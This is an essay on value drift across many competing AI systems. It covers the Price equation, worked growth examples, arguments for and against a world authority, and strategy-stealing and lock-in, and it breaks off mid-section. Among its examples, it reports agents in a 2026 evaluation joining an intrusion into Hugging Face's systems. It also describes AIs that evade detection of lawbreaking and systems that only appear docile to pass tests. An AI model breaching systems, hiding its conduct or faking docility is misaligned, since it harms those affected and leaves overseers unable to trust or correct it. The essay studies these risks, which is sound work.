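# Value drift among many AI systems of similar ability, and whether it calls for global governance

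## How the alignment problem changes when there are many AI systems

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on values that people would endorse. Value drift is change over time in the values that AI systems act on, either in one system or in the average across a population. How much drift matters depends partly on whether there will be one dominant AI system or many of similar ability. Much of the early writing on alignment assumed one dominant system. If there are many, even if every developer aligns its systems well at release, the values they act on could be quite different some years later.

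In the one-system scenario, a developer builds an AI that improves itself too fast for its rivals to keep up, and from then on its values determine most of what happens. The alignment problem is then easy to state, though it may be very hard to solve. The developer has to get the system right before it takes the lead, because nobody will be able to correct it afterwards.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for such a world, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could each be a singleton. Bostrom thought a singleton might be permanently stable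 once formed, and if one goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

In a multipolar world, many AI systems, or the groups that run them, have comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Whether such a world arrives depends on factors such as the size of the leader's head start and how quickly self-improvement compounds. We assume for now that it does.

The most obvious change is that each developer chooses values for its own systems, but no one chooses the resulting mix. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win the fights over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer,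 though no one had chosen that outcome for humanity.

AI systems' values also have to last. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the economists Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI systems that spread or die out partly according to how people treat them. They find that establishing alignment and sustaining it are separate problems. In their model, people can produce an aligned population by controlling which systems get deployed, but the alignment erodes once those restrictions end unless people keep rewarding helpful behaviour in some other way. They add that the alignment that survives may still be too little for humans to survive alongside the AI population.

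However, when there are many systems, one failure need not be fatal. Bostrom points out that a country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, or copy a neighbour that is doing better, and that none of these correctives would operate inside a bad singleton. Similarly, a badly aligned AI system among many good ones may lose its users, or the others may contain it, and its makers can learn from the mistake before they build the next one.

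This reassurance is limited, because systems that share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or the same infrastructure can fail together. A thousand copies of one model therefore don't provide a thousand independent chances of avoiding failure. The correctives also work only against local failures. If the whole population slowly shifts in the same direction, no unaffected systems remain for the others to copy.

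### Where drift comes from

Values drift for three reasons: makers modify their systems or systems modify themselves, systems influence one another, and competition favours some values over others. All three appear in work by the economist Sylvain Chassang, who treats alignment as a property of a population of AI systems. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulates a small economy of AI-run farms that grow hops and barley, trade to make beer, and decide how much of it to send to humans.

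A system's values can change as it revises its own principles. Each of Chassang's agents acts on a constitution, a written set of principles given to it as context, and rewrites it between rounds in response to results. An agent may begin with a principle about returning at least half the beer to humans. Repeated revisions aimed at performance can weaken that principle, merge it with a growth target, or drop it to make room for notes on which seeds yield best, even if nobody intends the change. Chassang compares this to a company whose charter keeps its language about the public good while profit and growth become the real criteria.

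Chassang's example of influence between systems is a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI. According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 AI agents in it took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chassang suggests that the deviance spread through ideas rather than through agents copying themselves, and that message boards and some visible successes helped deviant agents win others over. He offers this only as a plausible account. The spread of a course of action within one evaluation also falls short of a lasting change in values.

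The farms compete through growth. Some die each round, and the survivors take over the vacant plots in proportion to what they invest in expansion. Beer given to humans cannot be invested in expansion, so farms that give more of it away grow more slowly, even if none of them ever revises its constitution.

These three sources of drift fall under two terms, selection and transmission. Selection is drift that occurs because systems with some values gain resources, users or copies faster than others. Transmission is drift that occurs because values change as they pass to successors, copies or other systems through retraining, memory, text or imitation. It includes both change within a system and influence between systems.

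*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of evolution. On this view, adjusting a model's weights during a single training run is more like the growth of one organism than like evolution. A parent model produces a successor when it is fine-tuned, distilled (a new model is trained on its outputs) or used to build the next generation. Mutations are changes to the architecture, the mix of data or the feedback in training.

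Biological terms can mislead here because mutations in DNA are random, whereas developers, and increasingly AI systems, change models on purpose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible designs, in which current AIs design their descendants and humans decide which of them get resources. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, draws a similar distinction between selection among existing models and the inheritance of what a model has learned, which biologists would call Lamarckian. Deliberate design could make the transmission of values far more or far less faithful than it is among humans. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, that error correction could preserve complicated values indefinitely, and that people might reset a drifted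 system to an earlier state. A reset would correct errors in transmission, but it would not help a system that had kept its values and was losing to competitors because of them.

### The Price equation

The distinction between selection and transmission has an exact form. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, derived an equation that splits any change in a population's average into these two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives the modern statement of it. Three quantities are needed for each system:

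- z is the value of interest, for instance the share of its output that a system gives to humans.
- w is the system's growth factor, its size at the end of a period divided by its size at the start. Biologists call this fitness.
- Δz is the change in z between the system and its successor.

Write E for the average over all systems, weighted by their size at the start, and w̄ for the average of w. Then:

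**change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄**

Cov(w, z), the covariance of growth and value, is positive when systems with more of the value grow faster than the rest, negative when they grow more slowly, and zero when growth and value are not associated. Dividing it by average growth gives the selection term. The transmission term averages the changes in copying, giving more weight to systems that grow more. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, explains that a parent with few offspring contributes little to this average, however badly it transmits its traits.

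The proof takes two lines. After one period each system has grown by its own factor w and carries the value z + Δz, so the new average is E(w × (z + Δz)) / w̄. Subtracting the old average of z gives the result, because E(w × z) minus w̄ times the average of z is the covariance by definition. Gardner's version looks slightly simpler because he scales fitness to average one, so w̄ drops out.

The equation follows from definitions alone, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing. Gardner accepts this and defends the equation as a general definition of selection, in which selection is the part of the change that comes from some things becoming more or less common, and transmission is the rest. The split between the two therefore depends on which things one counts. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the equation to songs, treating the people who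 influenced a singer as the singer's parents. Under that approach, an AI system that persuades many others has many "offspring", and the spread of its ideas is partly selection. If the units are instead whole systems, weighted by size, the same persuasion counts as transmission, although the total change is the same.

### One period in numbers

In a group of 100 AI systems of equal size, half give 10% of their output to humans and grow 18% in a period. The other half give nothing and grow 20%. Average giving therefore starts at 5% of output.

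| | 50 givers | 50 non-givers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Growth factor w | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Output after one period | 59 | 60 | 119 |
| Share given at the start | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Share given afterwards, with perfect copying | 10% | 0% | 4.958% |
| Share given afterwards, if givers lose a hundredth of their commitment | 9.9% | 0% | 4.908% |

With perfect copying, only selection operates. The average of w × z is half of 1.18 × 10, or 5.90. The product of the two averages is 1.19 × 5, or 5.95. The covariance is therefore −0.05, and dividing it by 1.19, the average of w, gives a fall of about 0.042 percentage points.

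If each giver's commitment also shrinks by a hundredth in copying, from 10% to 9.9%, Δz is −0.1 for givers and zero for the rest. The average of w × Δz is then half of 1.18 × −0.1, or −0.059. Dividing by 1.19 gives a further drop of about 0.050 points. In this example, a copying error of one part in a hundred reduces average commitment slightly more than a growth gap of two percentage points does.

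These small effects compound. If the same growth rates held for 100 periods, selection alone would reduce average giving from 5% to about 1.6%, and selection and copying loss together would reduce it to about 0.6%.

In the selection-only case, no individual system changes. Every giver still gives its full 10% after 100 periods, so a safety test that examined the systems one at a time would detect no change. The drift appears only when someone weights the systems by how much of the world's output each controls.

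Selection also needs variation. Gardner shows that the covariance equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance, so if all 100 systems gave 10%, selection could not change average giving, however much giving reduced fitness. If one system gave nothing and the other 99 gave 10%, average giving would fall by less than 0.002 points in the first period. Drift of this kind would be very hard to notice at the start, when it might be easiest to stop.

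All of this depends on the growth rates, which the example assumes. Whether giving to humans slows a system's growth is an empirical question, and giving could instead speed it up. Lo and Zhao describe one way this could happen. Copies of one model can all break down at once, and they may need people to restore them. If people restore the helpful ones first, helpfulness acts as insurance against breakdowns, and selection can favour it. This works only if people can tell which systems are helpful and the systems continue to need people.

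Even when selection favours giving, average giving rises only if selection adds more than copying removes. Suppose people reward the givers enough that they grow 21% while the others still grow 20%. Selection now adds about 0.021 points to average giving, but copying loss still removes about 0.050, so the average falls. The givers would have to grow about 22.4% to hold the average steady in the first period. Frank notes that in biology, selection often improves a trait while transmission degrades it.

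### What "global governance" might mean

Most alignment work to date could be called single-system value design, in which a developer tries to make its AI system safe through training, written principles and tests. In the equation, a developer can choose the starting z of its own systems and try to keep Δz close to zero, but it has much less control over w, which depends on customers, competitors and the law. This limited control is the basic reason for thinking that a multipolar world needs more than good developers.

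Whether the additional measures have to be global governance depends on what the term covers. Broadly, it means rules that bind AI developers and systems in all relevant countries, and these rules vary widely in strength. The weakest are shared standards, such as a common test of whether a new model has kept the old one's commitments. These mainly affect transmission. Treaties are stronger. Governments could agree that every system must give its 10%, which would remove the advantage of giving nothing, but any holdouts would then grow fastest. The strongest form is a world authority that can enforce its rules on those who never agreed to them. It could act on selection directly by deciding which systems get to grow, but it would bring back the danger of the singleton, where a single change for the worse in whoever is in control affects everyone.

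Some possible remedies are hard to place on this scale. Assadi lists three conditions that could in principle stop competitive pressure from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. A defensive advantage involves no global rules, because communities that can easily defend themselves can ignore what their competitors do. Bostrom describes another hard case, a moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment. If compliance is easy enough to monitor, agents have a self-interested reason to join, and the code could spread to everyone without a government enforcing it. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, provided the code is demanding enough to coordinate behaviour across the world. So one can consistently hold that drift calls for worldwide coordination but not for a world government.

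There are four main views on what to do. One is that only a world authority can stop the drift, because any weaker arrangement leaves out somebody who gains by dropping values that make it harder to compete. Another is that good values in each system are enough, since a capable system that cares about people can compete as hard as its rivals and make sure its successors care about people too. Others favor rules between systems, under which those that break a shared norm lose trade, access or legal standing, so that systems benefit from keeping good values. Some reject the goal of stopping drift, and argue that people should let values change, as they have throughout history, rather than hold the future to present preferences.

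## The view that only a world authority can stop the drift

Some writers think that nobody taking part in a competition among AI systems can stop the drift it causes, and that the only cure is an agency strong enough to overrule every competitor. The argument is older than today's AI systems. Its supporters have mostly made it in essays and comment threads, so it has no standard version, but it goes roughly like this:

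1. AI systems, and the people who run them, differ in their values.
2. Systems with some values gain resources, users and copies faster than the rest.
3. Caring about humans costs something, so systems that care tend to be among the slower ones.
4. No participant can stop this alone, because anyone who holds back loses ground to those who don't.
5. So only an agency above all the competitors can stop it.

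The first two steps are hard to deny. People mostly disagree about whether care for humans slows a system down, whether the participants are as helpless as described, and how much power the proposed agency would need.

### How its supporters make the case

Bostrom gave an early version of this view in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which is more about humans and uploads (human minds copied onto computers) than about AI. He describes two ways in which competition could produce a rich, technologically advanced civilisation that contains nothing of value. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software because it works better, until no conscious minds remain. In the other, conscious minds survive, but play, art and love don't help them compete, so those who give these up for constant work multiply faster. Either could happen without anyone wanting it.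 Bostrom concludes that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of being do well.

In his essay on singletons, Bostrom calls this "deliberately reshaping the fitness function for the population". In the Price equation, the authority changes w, the growth factor, but not z. In the 100-system example, it could tax the non-givers until they too grew at 18%. Giving would then stop being a disadvantage without any system changing its values. Bostrom also expects a singleton to prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble for resources in space. He thinks one will probably form eventually, partly because political units have been getting larger since hunter-gatherer bands.

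The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known statement of the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, is his name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it would prefer another. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so when all the farms pollute, none makes any money. A filter that costs $300 a month stops one farm's pollution, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

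An owner who then disconnects his filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. They notice and start disconnecting theirs. Once 400 have done so, the first defector earns $600, less than he made when every filter was on, and the owners who still filter earn $300. A voluntary pact doesn't solve the problem, because each owner does best if all the others sign and he stays out.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, attributes much of the pessimism to an assumption that people are 100% selfish, and suggests assuming 95% instead. If that means an owner counts his neighbours' losses at 5% of his own, 95% is still too selfish to keep the filters running on this lake. Disconnecting a filter gains him $299 and costs the other farms $999 in total, so he would have to count their losses at about 30% to leave it running. Counting them at 5% is enough only where the harm to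 others is at least twenty times the gain. Some of the harms people fear from AI are that large relative to the gain, so a little concern for others could prevent the worst choices but not the ordinary, gradual ones.

Alexander's solution is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reads this as a call for a singleton. Alexander wrote in the same essay that perfect coordination from above risks producing a Stalin, but Carlsmith thinks he ends up accepting much of that risk. Carlsmith is more hesitant, because the case depends on facts that Alexander doesn't establish, such as how harmful competition between good agents would be and how much coordination we should expect from agents smarter than humans. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is pessimistic about AI, seems to expect sufficiently rational agents to avoid traps of this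 kind.

In a discussion under *Outside Views and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, one participant asked why preventing value drift would require a singleton, since the two seemed unrelated. The reply was that humanity's values can drift in aggregate even if no individual's do, because some values are easier to pass on than others. Someone who wants to fill the universe with pleasure has a fairly simple goal to give an AI. People with more complicated values have to stop and work out how to keep control of each new kind of AI before they can safely use it, while others deploy it at once.

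In this version, caring about humans can put a group at a disadvantage just by taking time. Suppose two equal groups grow 20% per period, but one stops growing for half a period at each of ten new designs. By the end, it has lost five periods of growth, and its share of combined output has fallen from 50% to about 29%.

The reply assumes that careful developers can't do much of the safety work in advance, on the grounds that control methods depend on the AI's design. It also assumes that the hasty group benefits from its haste, which is less clear. If a developer loses control of its own AI, the resources the AI gathers may do the developer no good. But they still put everyone else at a disadvantage, so the argument holds even if haste is foolish.

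Carlsmith points to Dan Hendrycks and Andrew Critch for stories in which this kind of competition leads to an AI catastrophe. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks bases his case on the expectation that natural selection will become a dominant force in AI development and will favour selfish systems. He calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

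One of his examples compares an AI instructed never to break the law with an AI instructed not to get caught breaking it. The second has all the first one's options and more, so it will do better whenever an undetected crime would help it. Such differences could add up quickly, since a generation of AI systems might last minutes instead of the decades a human generation takes.

However, having more options isn't always an advantage. A bank may prefer to lend to a firm whose AI cannot commit fraud. An AI that can commit fraud has an advantage if other parties can't tell the two systems apart, but it may lose that advantage if they can.

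### What happens over 50 and 200 periods

In the 100-system example, givers grow 18% per period and non-givers 20%, so after n periods the givers' share of all resources is 1.18ⁿ / (1.18ⁿ + 1.20ⁿ). The table shows this share over time, assuming perfect copying, and includes a variant in which the givers give a fixed amount.

| Periods | Givers' share if they always give 10% | Average giving, as a share of all output | Givers' share if the total gift stays at 5 units |
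|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 50 | 30% | 3.0% | 47% |
| 100 | 16% | 1.6% | 47% |
| 200 | 3% | 0.3% | 47% |

The middle columns illustrate the argument. After 200 periods, a gap of two percentage points, which a customer might not notice, has left almost everything with systems that give humans nothing, even though none of the givers has become less generous.

These figures assume that the givers hand over a constant share of their output. The last column assumes a constant amount instead. In the first period the givers hand over 5 of their 50 units, which leaves them with 59 units afterwards instead of 60. If people need only those 5 units each period, however large the economy becomes, the givers lose one unit of growth each time, which soon becomes trivial next to their output. Their share falls to about 47% and stays there. The result therefore depends heavily on whether human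 interests take a fixed amount of resources or a fixed fraction. Food and shelter for everyone look more like a fixed amount, while human review of every important decision would be closer to a fixed fraction, since the number of decisions grows with the economy.

The example also leaves out defence. The givers keep trading with the non-givers and never try to restrain them, and the non-givers never try to seize what the givers own. Allowing for defence could change the result in either direction. If 99 systems give and one does not, the one that doesn't needs about 273 periods to grow as large as the other 99 combined. That gives the majority a long time to notice and respond if a period lasts a year, but only a little over five years if it lasts a week.

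The systems in the example don't learn. Real givers might find ways to help people using fewer resources, and real customers might learn which systems to avoid. Learning could also hurt, if givers look at the growth figures and stop giving, as the owners on Alexander's lake do. The example leaves out that possibility, which makes it too favorable to the givers in that respect.

The amount humans receive can grow even as their share falls. After 50 periods, humans in the example receive nearly 4,000 times as much as they did at the start, because the givers' output has grown that much. The falling share still matters because this kind of growth can't continue forever. If total output stayed at its starting level of 100 units and only the shares changed, the amount humans receive would fall from 5 units to about a third of a unit after 200 periods. Shares also affect who gets things that go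 to the highest bidder, such as land and energy, and who gets their way in a dispute.

### How obedient systems could still produce a bad outcome

The risks discussed so far come from AI systems that don't care about humans. A related argument holds that the main problem would remain even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. This isn't value drift in the strict sense, since each system may stay committed to its owner throughout. But which owners' goals count for most could change, and the overall outcome could stop being guided by anyone's goals.

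Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a hypothetical "production web." Software companies begin selling AI assistants that help managers make more profitable decisions. The assistants do this well, so managers let them run more of the business. Companies with mostly automated management negotiate faster than those that wait for humans, so they increasingly deal with one another. Eventually, firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing supply nearly everything the others need and no longer depend on the human economy.

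At first people benefit, since goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Outsiders find it harder and harder to understand what the companies are doing. By the time it becomes clear that the companies' production goals don't include keeping humans alive in the long run, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies go on using up or damaging things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

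Critch argues that no single company is essential to the story. If one board had refused to automate, a competitor would have taken its place, and the steps could have happened in a different order. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to much the same result whichever agents carry it out, so fixing the agents one by one does little to change the outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the idea from companies to society as a whole. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. Elections and consumer choice matter too, but partly because of this dependence, which AI could remove in several places at once.

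In the economy, firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Wages make up less of total income, so people have less to spend, and production shifts towards what other firms and AI systems buy. In culture, AI systems act as companions and advisers and write more of what people read. Ideas once had to appeal to humans to spread, but AI systems can produce ideas and pass them on to one another whether or not humans like them. The state has depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI for policing and administration has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues can often neglect theirs.

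These changes reinforce one another. Normally, voters who dislike what companies are doing can demand regulation. But a state whose main source of revenue is AI will hesitate to regulate it, and the voters may be getting their political information from AI systems. People could lose most of their influence this way without anyone plotting against them.

An obvious objection to both accounts is that obedient systems ought to help. If each owner has an AI that understands the situation and serves the owner's interests, it should warn the owner of the coming disaster and help negotiate a way out. People who own shares in AI companies would also still have incomes, and officials would still be human beings with consciences. This objection is strongest against Critch's ending, in which almost everyone dies, since nearly every owner has reason to prevent that. It is weaker against a slow loss of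 influence that makes some owners very rich. A warning also doesn't produce agreement by itself, as in the lake example, where the owners already understand what is happening to the water.

So the obedience arguments support rules for the whole system in addition to good design of each part, but they give less support to a singleton. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence and strengthening human institutions. An all-powerful state that no longer needed its citizens would be an example of the disempowerment the paper describes.

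### Whether AI development is more like breeding

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute the biological part of the argument. They accept that AI development may meet a minimal definition of natural selection, because AI systems vary and developers keep some and drop others. But they deny that it must therefore produce the selfishness found in wild animals. In their view, evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, but people have bred many of their descendants, dogs, to be friendly and obedient.

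On this account, AI developers choose which systems to build on, as breeders do, and they can choose the docile ones. Fierce competition between developers need not change this, since customers generally want products that follow instructions. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, ordinary natural selection would take over and the danger could be grave.

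This is a good reply to the claim that selection as such makes AI selfish, but a weaker one to the five-step argument, because breeders compete too. A breeder who selects for what buyers want will outsell one who selects for what is good for everybody. Some buyers want a guard dog that obeys its owner and attacks strangers, and that dog is thoroughly domesticated. The AI systems in Critch's story are tame in the same way. They serve the companies that run them, and the harm falls on people outside the arrangement.

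Domestication also depends on the breeders staying in charge. They have to be able to see the traits they are selecting for, but a system that only appears docile would pass their tests. They also have to keep doing the selecting themselves. Hendrycks expects competition to erode this, because a company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than one that doesn't. When AI systems design their successors and decide which to deploy, humans are no longer breeding them, even if they still give formal approval. Which comparison fits therefore depends on how much of the design and selection people do themselves, and that may differ between developers.

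The objection does shift the burden of proof to Hendrycks. To get from "AI systems compete" to "AI systems will be selfish", he must show that the people selecting the systems want selfishness, fail to notice it, or have lost control of the process. Each is possible, and each calls for a different remedy. Laws could address customers who want ruthless systems, but undetected selfishness calls for testing, since a world authority couldn't tax or ban a trait it couldn't identify.

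### How much authority the argument supports

If caring for humans is a competitive disadvantage and no participant can stop the drift alone, then something has to limit the competition. The argument doesn't show that this must be a world government or a single AI, although people often think it does.

In the lake example, a fine of $300 a month for running without a filter would be enough, because disconnecting gains an owner only $299. The authority that collects it must cover every farm and be able to make owners pay, but it doesn't need to own the farms, decide what they grow, or merge all thousand into one. Bostrom's singleton has much wider powers, though he allows that a superintelligent one might use them only to enforce a few background rules, almost unnoticed, while many independent agents pursued their own goals. It would still have those powers, and a later section discusses the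 danger that such an authority drifts or becomes impossible to correct.

Supporters of a singleton reply that an authority can fine the strongest competitor only if it can make that competitor pay. If the competitor's resources grow by 20% a period, the authority's must keep up, or the competitor will eventually refuse. A regulator that stays stronger than every possible challenger indefinitely has most of the features of a singleton, even if it isn't called one.

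The answer is convincing if the authority has to stand alone, but much less so if most of the competitors back it. To restrain one non-giver among 99 givers, the authority needs only the strength the givers are willing to lend it, and early on they have about 99 times the non-giver's resources. The givers would then have to act before they stop being a majority. In the original example the two sides begin equal, so the givers would have to act at once.

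Alexander's own essay suggests another gap in the argument. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, criticises it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen hates the system, but it survives without a dictator. Alexander uses the story to show how people can become stuck, but it also shows that a rule can bind everyone with no agency above them, provided they enforce it on one another. It does not show whether AI systems could do this for a rule worth having.

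How far the limits must reach depends on how far the competition reaches. If AI companies compete for customers, a large country can set conditions for selling in its market, and foreign companies must meet them or stay out. These rules protect care for humans inside the country without a world government. In military competition, however, a country can't protect itself from a rival's weapons by refusing to buy them. The case for worldwide limits is therefore strongest where states expect to lose wars if they hold back, which is also where they are least willing to accept an authority above them. Even a world government may not be enough. Bostrom notes that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach, and the same competition could begin again with them.

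Carlsmith thinks it should be illegal to build biological weapons in a basement and that regulating nuclear weapons is fine, so if the reasoning behind these existing laws extends to AI, he thinks people should accept what follows. That reasoning can justify strict limits on particular activities, in some cases worldwide, but people don't take the ban on basement bioweapons to mean that there should be only one laboratory.

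If caring for humans puts a system at little or no disadvantage, even these limits may not be needed to defend against selection. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that aligned actors can gain lasting influence as effectively as unaligned ones by using the same strategies. If this is true, it would remove most of the growth gap on which the five-step argument depends.

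## The view that good values in each system are enough

Some people think competition among AI systems is not itself the problem. If a system that cares about people can gain resources as fast as one that doesn't, and keeps caring for as long as the competition lasts, it may not matter much that nobody is in charge. Developers would have to build good systems and make sure those systems start with most of the world's resources. After that, neither selection nor transmission would change the mix of values much.

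The view is correct only if serving human interests makes a system only slightly less competitive, and if the system's values survive the learning, copying and redesign it undergoes.

### Matching a rival's strategy

The strategy-stealing assumption concerns the first of these. Its name comes from an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any move, then follow the same strategy as if she were the second player. Both would always win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy, though the argument doesn't show how the first player should play.

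Paul Christiano applies similar reasoning to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources and power useful for many goals. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and humans, helped by aligned AI, hold the other 99%. The humans can act as 99 groups, each as large as the unaligned AI and able to do whatever it does, so there is no reason to expect the AI to end up with more than any one group. Each should get 1% of the influence on average, which leaves humans with 99%. Humans could do better by working together to shut the unaligned AI down.

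The 99% is an average. If the competitors end up sharing the world, humans get 99% of it. If one competitor ends up with everything, humans have a 99% chance of winning and a 1% chance of getting nothing. The argument also implies only that humans can expect to keep the share they start with. If unaligned AI already holds half of all resources when the competition begins, humans should expect to keep only half.

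The assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist and be within humans' reach, not that they spy on the unaligned AI and copy it. But they will probably need AI as capable as the unaligned one to find that strategy, so they have to solve alignment first. Otherwise they can't match the unaligned AI's thinking.

Even then, there is a problem if small groups can destroy large ones. An unaligned AI with 1% of resources might secretly prepare a weapon that kills people and leaves machines running. The 99 human groups may not know they have an opponent before the attack, and they couldn't retaliate afterward because they would be dead. The same weapon would also be useless against the AI. The arithmetic therefore works best for slow competition over resources, and much less well for sudden attacks.

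In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai worried instead that an aligned AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than an AI that pursues its own goal without interference. People neglect the distant future, for instance, and may reject a good strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano replied that a user doesn't have to choose the strategy, because she can ask the AI to make money and keep her in control of the proceeds, or more generally to gather influence that she can use later. Dai thought this was much broader than the wishes Christiano had described elsewhere, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano answered that he meant what people would want on reflection.

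An AI that takes only the steps its user understands is easy to correct but probably slow. If it instead takes the steps she would approve of after long reflection, it can compete, but she has to trust its judgement about what those steps are.

Christiano also worries that people will hand resources to unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. No strategy available to the aligned systems would prevent that.

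### Competing now and giving later

Carl Shulman gives a reason to think that caring about others can bring very little competitive disadvantage. He imagines two civilisations spreading through space, one that wants to create happy lives and one that wants only to spread as fast as it can. The second puts no resources into happiness, but the first can still spread at nearly full speed if it waits to create happy lives until it has reached the most distant galaxies it can get to.

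The only disadvantage during the race is that each probe must carry instructions about what to do afterwards. A probe already needs an enormous store of technical and astronomical data, so Shulman suggests that these instructions might add one part in a billion to it and slow the probe by a trillionth. When the faster civilisation has travelled 10 billion light years, the other is a hundredth of a light year behind. The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends long before this difference matters, though it would eventually decide the race if space offered unlimited resources in every direction.

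The same strategy has a large effect in the example of 100 AI systems, where average giving fell from 5% of all output to 1.6% over 100 periods because the givers grew more slowly. If the givers instead give nothing for those 100 periods, they grow as fast as the non-givers and still hold half of all resources at the end. They can then give 10% of their output, which is 5% of all output. That single gift is about 97% as large as everything they would have given over those 100 periods by giving steadily.

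But delay only postpones the decline, unless growth has stopped by the time the givers start giving or they can defend what they have with few resources. If the others are still growing at 20%, the givers' share falls just as it would have before, and 100 periods later it is down to 16%. Shulman's race ends because of physical limits, but competition between companies or armies has no obvious end, and at any given moment it may look wiser to wait a little longer.

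People also can't wait 100 periods to eat, but a gift of fixed size can feed them, and it takes only a small share of the givers' wealth once the economy has grown. Protecting things that nobody can replace is harder to postpone. A civilisation racing through empty galaxies can burn some of them for speed and still have plenty left for its purposes. On Earth, a ruthless competitor would use up the farmland and drinking water that people live on, so a system that cares about people can't match that strategy and make up for it later.

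Delay also hides the values that people want to check. While the givers wait, they behave exactly like systems that will never give anything, so customers can't reward them for generosity, and a regulator who looks only at behaviour can't tell which systems to trust.

### How digital systems could keep their goals

The strategy of waiting works only if the system that ends up with the resources would still give them away. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence would let an institution preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By artificial general intelligence they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

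Their simplest argument is that AI could preserve values better than speech and writing, which people have always had to rely on and which lose a great deal. We can't ask the writers of the Bible what they think about a new technology, for example. But an institution could store an entire AI mind that understands its principles, along with extensive records of what its founders thought, and consult that mind whenever a new question came up.

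Exact copying would protect such a mind from small errors. Suppose each stored copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. Other codes are more efficient than plain repetition. Similar methods work for computation, where the extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The institution would keep copies in many places to protect against earthquakes and fires, so only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

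None of this prevents values from changing when everything works correctly. An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and if its values are mixed up with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in humans, learning might change them. Voting among copies doesn't help if the same persuasive argument changes every copy's values.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose checks on the systems that learn. An institution could frequently reset an AI to a state it has already tested. If a job requires long experience, less experienced copies could watch the AI doing it and block anything catastrophic. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each the facts in a different order, and see whether they agree. Existing systems could also test each proposed successor in simulated emergencies and inspect its internal workings before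 letting it take over.

AI systems would lack several causes of change in human values. People's goals shift as they age, go hungry or come under social pressure, probably because this was useful to our ancestors. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could leave these tendencies out. AI systems also needn't die, so an institution they ran wouldn't have to hand power to a new generation every few decades. It is unclear how much this matters. Finnveden and colleagues mention Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but also Anders Sandberg's analysis suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power for only four more years.

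They are more confident about storage than about learning. For learning, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. Even if they are right that people could build stable systems, people may not do so. Experiments on present-day systems, described in a later section, are a better guide to what happens without such precautions.

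### Why the view needs both supports
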